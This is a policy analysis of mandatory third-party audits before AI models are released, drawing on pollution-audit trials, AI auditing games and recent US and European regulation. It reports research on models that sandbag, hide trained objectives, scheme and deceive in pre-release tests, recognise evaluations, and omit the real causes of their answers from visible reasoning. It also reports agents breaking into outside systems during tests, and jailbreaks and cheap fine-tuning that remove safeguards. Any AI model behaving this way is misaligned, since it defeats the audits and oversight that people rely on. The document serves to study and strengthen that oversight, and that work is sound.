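Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings fell just below the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

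The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was much less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new system about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% drop. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme readings, which Duflo and colleagues believed were genuine. When they capped the top 1%, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

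The dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a separate part of the trial that also suggests penalties matter. Government inspectors visited some factories about twice as often as others and cited them for more violations, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In the preliminary results, pollution at these factories did not fall significantly.

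An NSF audit would carry a more direct penalty, because a model that failed could not be released. But if NSF usually granted the certificate despite a bad report, developers would have little reason to fix the faults the auditor found.

#### What the trial cannot separate

Each factory in the new system got all the changes, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately.

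They also thought each part would work poorly alone. An auditor who got a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money without doing better work. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting business despite the checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus mattered. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change between the two years could have caused the rise.

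In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors across the state. Software chooses the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator has any say, and the factory pays a fixed price. An agency that wanted to copy this for AI would need to know whether developers can safely pay for audits if someone else chooses the auditor.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants played companies and others played auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a company treated its workers and others responsibly, then decided whether to give it a good report. The audit fee was the same in every version of the game.

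When companies both chose and paid their auditors, 74% of reports were good. Payment alone did not make auditors more lenient, since 60% of reports were good when companies paid but the computer matched them with auditors at random, compared with 64% when companies neither chose nor paid their auditors.

The auditors seem to have been returning a favour to the companies that chose them, and had not convinced themselves that those companies were better. Companies also rewarded leniency when they could. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time were much more likely than stricter ones to be a company's first choice.

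A second study had weaker results. The shares of good reports were 69%, 64% and 62%, differences small enough to be due to chance. But when the evidence pointed to bad practices, which is the situation that matters most for safety, auditors the company had chosen still gave it a good report 42% of the time, about twice as often as the others.

Earlier experiments by Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, similarly found that auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, instead of managers, could hire and fire them.

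These were short games, and the participants in Pensamiento and Valdés's study were mostly about 20 years old. The auditors in that study also didn't have to work to get their evidence, so it could not detect the kind of corner-cutting that was common in Gujarat. Still, the experiments and the field trial both support the conclusion that the audited party should not choose the auditor.

NSF should therefore choose the auditor itself, preferably by a random draw from those with the right skills and no financial ties to the universities. It matters less whether the fee passes through the universities' budget, as long as NSF fixes the amount and the universities cannot withhold it. The fee has to cover a full audit, because if NSF let auditors compete on price alone, it could get the cheap, incomplete audits that Gujarat had.

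The draw would have to happen early. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn. An auditor assigned for all three years of the award could review the training plan and examine the checkpoints before judging the final model. The auditor and the universities might grow friendly over that time, so NSF should assign a different auditor to their next project.

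### Finding a planted fault

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, but an auditor of a language model could be honest and still miss a dangerous fault. Researchers run auditing games to find out how often this happens. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training process scored its answers, and not to reveal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

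This showed that auditors can uncover a fault that a model has been trained to hide. But four teams looking for one fault is too small a sample to establish a detection rate, and differences in skill could explain why one team failed. The game also included no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it was not a hard test of whether the teams would raise false alarms.

#### Models that hide what they can do

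The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included such decoys in a harder game with outside researchers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is a serious problem for release audits because a model that does it on a virology test would get its certificate.

The investigators received five models. Two had been trained to underperform on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the investigators could question the models and examine the numbers inside them, but could not train them further. After up to 160 combined hours of work, they classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two trained to underperform and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones.

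In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning worked much better for measuring ability than for detecting deception. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

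For a release certificate, it hardly matters whether the universities' model had been hiding anything, because NSF needs to know how well the model could answer virology questions after fine-tuning. The auditor should therefore give the model a few correct examples, test it again, and count the higher score.

Taylor and colleagues warned that their models may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbagged on its own. Their study also had only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail.

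### Access to prompts, weights and training data

*AuditBench*, a larger experiment, used an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

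| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends messages and sets the model's general instructions | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Has the model write what a user would say next | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Writes the start of the model's answer and lets it finish | 51.6% |
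| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three assisted versions, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too rarely or chose poor prompts. More access is therefore not enough if an auditor lacks the time or skill to use it.

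Tools for examining a model's internals were less useful than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models and slightly lowered it on the groups trained most strongly against confessing. Honesty steering was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

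These results do not justify limiting auditors to a public chatbot. The best prompting tools need controls, such as raw text completion, that many hosted services do not offer. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model or an expert might make better use of the audited model's internals.

Training data can reveal faults that questioning misses. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model rarely exposed a planted loyalty to a politician. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data flagged some of the examples that had instilled the loyalty, although the samples were small.

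*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that received the fine-tuning data and the model before and after fine-tuning. It caught 50% of harmful fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Because most models are harmless, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 out of 1,000 models were harmful, the auditor would catch five and wrongly flag about ten others, so two out of three alarms would be false. A single alarm should lead to a closer look but should not be enough to refuse a certificate.

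#### Planted and natural faults

All of these experiments used deliberately planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues noted that such faults may be easier to find, because fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training could be more widely spread.

Planted faults could also be harder to find, because researchers trained these models to fool an auditor. A university that accidentally produced a dangerous model would not have hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues thought their game best represented a malicious developer. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the success rates are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many dangerous models an audit would miss.

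#### What access the award should guarantee

The award should explicitly give the auditor the weights, the right to fine-tune them, the training data and the saved checkpoints, particularly if NSF asks only for AAL-1, the assurance level that relies most on the developer's own information. Sharing the weights with the auditor reveals little that the universities want to keep secret, since they plan to publish them anyway. A company with a hosted model has more to protect, but it could let the auditor run tests and fine-tune copies on the company's own computers, so the weights never leave the company.

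The auditor also needs enough time. A team of four working full-time for the six weeks in the invented award would have 960 hours, four times as many as the investigators had in the sandbagging game. The team would also have to examine other risks, so it could not spend all of that time looking for hidden abilities.

### Repeat audits

The repeat measurements in Gujarat cost only about $180 per factory per year. Repeating AI audits would be expensive if a second auditor had to redo the whole audit. At $1 million per audit, repeating a random 20% of audits would add an average of $200,000 to the cost of each award.

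Partial checks would be much cheaper. A second auditor could use the hash to confirm that it had the same file, then rerun the 200 virology questions and some of the fine-tuning. This would catch an auditor who had skipped a test or made up a score. NSF could also watch for scores that cluster just below the 60% limit, as the pollution readings did. To be confident of a pattern, though, it would need far more audits than it is likely to fund in a year.

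To look for faults that the first auditor missed, the second should use different methods. In *AuditBench*, one model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, and ordinary chat exposed this in only one run out of 16. At that rate, three independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of finding it at least once:

1 − (15/16)^3 ≈ 0.18

By contrast, with assisted text completion the agent found the same behaviour in 15 runs out of 16.

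The engineering colleges could check a smokestack audit by measuring the soot again, but a model's safety has no true value that a second instrument can measure. Even if the repeat audit is careful, both auditors might use tests that overlook the same danger, and they would then agree and both be wrong. A bonus for matching the second auditor could make this worse by discouraging the first from reporting anything unusual.

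NSF could avoid part of this problem by testing auditors on models whose faults it already knows. Duflo and colleagues discussed a similar idea from economic theory, in which a shop owner secretly adds $20 to the till to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought it would be impractical to ask factories to pollute more to test their auditors. Such a test would be fairly easy with AI, because NSF could have researchers plant a fault in a copy of a model and keep that copy secure. NIST plans to test DNA screening services in much the same way.

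The test should include harmless models too, or an auditor could pass by flagging everything. If auditors missed obvious faults or raised too many false alarms, NSF could then remove them from its approved list. It could pay more to those who did well.

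## Pre-release testing and auditing of AI models in practice

The companies that train frontier models already let outsiders test some of them before release. Nearly all of this testing is voluntary, and no federal grant requires it. In June 2026 the US government held back two companies' models, imposing export controls on one company and making a request to the other.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

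CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first testing agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because an ordinary version may refuse a dangerous request that the model could easily carry out, and testers need to know what the model can do as well as what it refuses. CAISI can also test models in classified settings with experts from other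 agencies.

The public learns little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier company. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 40 evaluations found a serious fault, or whether any delayed a release.

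The institute did publish a few early results. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) succeeded in most of the American safeguard tests. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier and kept it on sale. No rule defined a failing result, and an award that depends on a certificate would need that definition in advance.

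### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

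The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. This access comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their own weaknesses early. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The invented NSF award allows eight weeks for its audit and decision, nearly twice the final order's 30-day limit.

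Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This does not ban licensing, because agencies keep any power they have under other laws. The order mentions grants only once, when it directs OMB to look for grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for finding software flaws, and it attaches no safety terms to that money.

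The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not become a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological virus. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. It noted that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources for testing unclear.

#### The unpublished framework

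White House officials said on August 3 that their AI framework was finished. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day they met representatives of more than ten companies to go through it. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* in the Chinese business daily Yicai, only the companies at the meeting received the details, and some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them.

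The framework does not apply to open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Two people at the meeting said government advisers had told the companies they would not run these tests on open-weight models for now. The tests therefore leave out the models that nobody can withdraw after release. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so perhaps few would have reached the NSA's threshold, but outsiders cannot check this while the threshold is secret.

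According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology through secret, voluntary rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President on September 9 to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that he had not done so.

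Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what to look for. These reasons do not apply to the testing procedure, since the government could publish its deadlines, the access it expects and how to challenge a result without revealing the questions.

### Releases the government delayed or narrowed

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

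The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that an American company had described to officials, according to public reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The jailbreak supposedly let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the concern. It adds that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

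According to Digital Policy Alert, the department let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 from June 26 and ended the order on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

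This route applies even to companies that have never taken a grant, but its legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating a model, or remote access to one, as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

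In late June, the government limited a second release by request when two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies took part, each with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

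CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI set July 9 as the public launch date, 13 days after the preview began. For the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 13-day delay would cost about $36 million in profit.

Officials' accounts of these events conflict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

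When OpenAI agreed to wait, the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. That is a far stronger threat than losing a research grant, and OpenAI had no grant at stake.

#### Delays the companies chose

Developers have also delayed models themselves. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. In November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections. Its chief executive said the company might wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest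 frontier model to address security*).

These decisions show that companies sometimes accept a costly delay even when no outside auditor is involved. In each case, the company also set its own standard and could have lowered it.

A developer can also choose not to have a model tested. In September, Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

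### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a short agreement about frontier AI called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The steps are voluntary, although the President called the agreement "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

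The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the new deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
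- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

As Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a new model the following week before the auditor had looked at it, and still meet every deadline.

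The published commitments also leave out most of what a release condition would need. They set no penalty for missing a deadline and do not make a release depend on the auditor's findings. They do not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the report, or who decides whether an auditor is qualified. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken promises this vague.

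Under the Accord, the company hires the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in the Gujarat trial. The Accord may still help an agency write a future grant condition. Six of the largest companies should have auditors under contract by early 2027, and the agency could first learn from those auditors' prices and methods. The Accord also states that laws and regulations might later make its steps compulsory.

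### What outside testers were given and what they found

Three assessments show how much the value of a pre-release test depends on its timing and on what the developer shares.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR about four weeks of access, let it see some of the model's full reasoning, and answered questions about the training. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 4.5 hours. It judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a disaster by automating AI research or operating beyond human control, because it thought a model would need to complete much longer tasks to do either.

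OpenAI released the model. METR based its conclusion partly on answers from OpenAI that it could not fully check, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for deception in 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It trained the model further and released a later version in May, saying it had largely dealt with the problem.

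Apollo's advice to Anthropic is a rare public case of outside testers advising against a model's release. The advice worked because Apollo saw the model while Anthropic could still change it. But customers received a later version than the one Apollo had examined, and under the hypothetical award that version would have needed its own audit.

Fable 5 was tested more extensively. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company warned that someone would probably find one eventually, and it relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got through.

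Officials learned of the narrower jailbreak behind the June order only after the launch. Thousands of hours of testing had not prevented a dispute over a newly found weakness, whether or not it was as serious as they feared. Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off the day the order arrived, which would have been impossible if it had published the model's weights.

### Obstacles to certifying that a model is safe

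#### Tests show only what the testers brought out

A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it is given. Davidson, Denain and colleagues studied techniques for improving a trained model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant test as much as five times the training compute would have. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% of the original training.

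A fivefold increase would make the hypothetical award's model comparable to one trained on about 3 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. The auditor can try the techniques known at the time of the audit, but somebody may publish a better one a year later, which would make the model more dangerous even though the certified file had not changed.

NSF could allow for later gains in a model's score by setting the cutoff below the score it considers dangerous. Suppose that score is 60% on the virology test, and NSF expects better techniques to add ten points over the next two years. It would then refuse to certify any model that scored above 50%, including the universities' model if it scored 52%. NSF would have to guess how large to make the margin, and a large one would block many harmless models.

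Rare failures cause a separate difficulty. If an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A model with that failure rate would answer about 3,000 out of a million such requests from the public. Even this estimate assumes that the auditor's requests resemble those of real attackers, who keep changing their wording until the model answers.

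#### Models can recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the audit than afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

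A model may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. To check whether recognition affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. An outside auditor would need the model's weights to repeat this check, which is another reason for an award to guarantee access to them.

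#### Visible reasoning tells the auditor less

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of deception or cheating on a task. But the written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and picking out the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

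If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out but continue the behaviour. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out the steps. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer ever scored the reasoning during training, as METR did with GPT-5, and check the answer against the training records. If the developer did, reasoning that shows no bad intentions would be very weak evidence for a certificate.

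#### Users can change open weights

Removing a downloaded model's safeguards costs little. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities. Audits should therefore give an open-weight model almost no credit for refusing harmful requests.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training text works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were trained on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still knew little about the subject after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, although they could use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. The universities in the hypothetical award could filter their text in the same way, and the auditor could inspect the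 filter before training began. At least for hazards that depend on specialised knowledge, it is therefore better to attach a safety condition to the training plan than to the final test.

### The supply and independence of auditors

The number of auditors a condition would require depends on how thorough the audits are. As a rough guide to scale, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. If four people spent six weeks on each model, all 30 audits would take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 people working for a year. If each audit took 5,000 hours, in line with the thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5's safeguards alone, the audits would take more than 80 people a year.

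Those are small numbers for a profession, but few people know both how language models work and how someone might make a pathogen or break into a network. AI companies want to hire the same people. Auditors also need secure computers, because a test can itself do harm. Shortly before the August meeting at the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to 高.

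No official US body accredits auditors of frontier models, so a company can choose almost anyone as its auditor and call them independent.

A tester that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR has not charged companies for its published evaluations, but it needs their permission to see a model before release. A company may deny its next model to a tester that publishes a harsh report, and it need not give a reason. A grant condition could remove this pressure by requiring the recipient to give testers access.

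#### A clearing house

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body to act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. It would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal borrows from company accounting, where an independent board with government oversight accredits auditors.

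Neutral assignment of auditors, which Gujarat adopted after the trial, is the most valuable part. The voluntary fee is the weakest because a company could join while its reports were good and leave after a bad one. A funding notice could prevent grantees from doing this by requiring them to use an auditor that the clearing house assigns. NSF would then not have to build its own list of approved auditors.

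Google has suggested an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, that would verify voluntary safety audits. How well it worked would depend heavily on who ran it and whether it could remove an auditor that a large member company liked.

#### Federally funded research centres

Government testers also have a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. Under this arrangement, nobody outside the agencies involved can catch a mistake.

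The memo recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do technical work for federal agencies under long-term contracts that restrict their work for others, so they do not depend on developers' fees. They already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. The agencies would still make the final decision.

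These centres could start sooner than a new clearing house. They would be independent of the developers but not of the government that pays for them, which matters if a university suspects that officials want to block its model for political reasons. NSF could use them to test for dangerous abilities that involve classified knowledge and leave the rest of the audit to private firms.

### Audit duties in state and European law

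State and European laws apply to developers based on the models they make or sell, regardless of who funds them. California's SB 53 requires disclosure of outside testing but not audits. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

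Like California's law, New York's amended RAISE Act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and a July 2025 code of practice describes an accepted way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests.

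The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. The second exception is realistic while auditors are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow.

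Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the European Commission how it does so. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not certify models before release, but it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one.

| Measure | Who it covers | Outside examination | Power over release | Penalty |
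|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Government tests before and after release | None | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of covered closed models that volunteer | Up to 30 days of government access | None under the order | None in the order |
| White House Accord | Six companies | External auditor, with no date for finishing | None | None announced |
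| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Independent evaluators for signatories, with exceptions | Commission can ask for withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Proposed grant condition | Recipients of the money | Audit before release | No release without a certificate | Loss of funding and possible exclusion |

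None of the existing measures would require an audit of the universities' model in the hypothetical award. The model is too small for the Californian and European rules, the White House framework excludes open-weight models, and the universities are not parties to the Accord.

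## What experts, universities and companies say

Opinions can show how much support an audit condition would have and what the people affected expect it to cost, but even expert opinions cannot establish that audits make releases safer.

### Surveys of experts

In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The survey contained 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded.

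Of these respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, and the same share agreed that they should have third parties audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.9 for risk assessments, 1.8 for third-party model audits and 1.3 for third-party audits of a company's governance.

Steps that involved a government were less popular. Registering large training runs with a state body averaged 1.1, and notifying one before deployment averaged 0.9. Respondents from AI companies rated notification at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. An audit condition would involve the government as well as an auditor, so the 98% figure probably overstates support for it. Respondents gave an average rating of 1.1 to treating model updates much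 like new models, as the invented NSF award does when it requires a new certificate after fine-tuning.

Schuett and colleagues chose which experts to survey and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. People who liked the proposals may also have been more willing to answer. The statements were deliberately abstract, and respondents might have agreed less if the survey had specified how each practice would work. For example, an expert could agree that companies should commission audits without agreeing that a failed audit should stop a release.

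In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts judged how well various measures would reduce risks from general-purpose AI. Between 62% and 87% rated third-party audits before deployment as effective, depending on the type of risk. At least 91% thought each measure in the survey was technically feasible. These judgments are predictions, so the experiments on auditors are better evidence of what audits can find.

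### Polls of the public

Polls also find that most Americans support testing before release, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found in June 2026 that 89% of 1,690 adults supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The other 11% were opposed, so the results apparently include no "unsure" category. In the same poll, 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

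That month the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models to the government for a safety check before release, or should be able to choose whether to let the government test them. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65% chose required review, 22% chose voluntary review and 14% were unsure.

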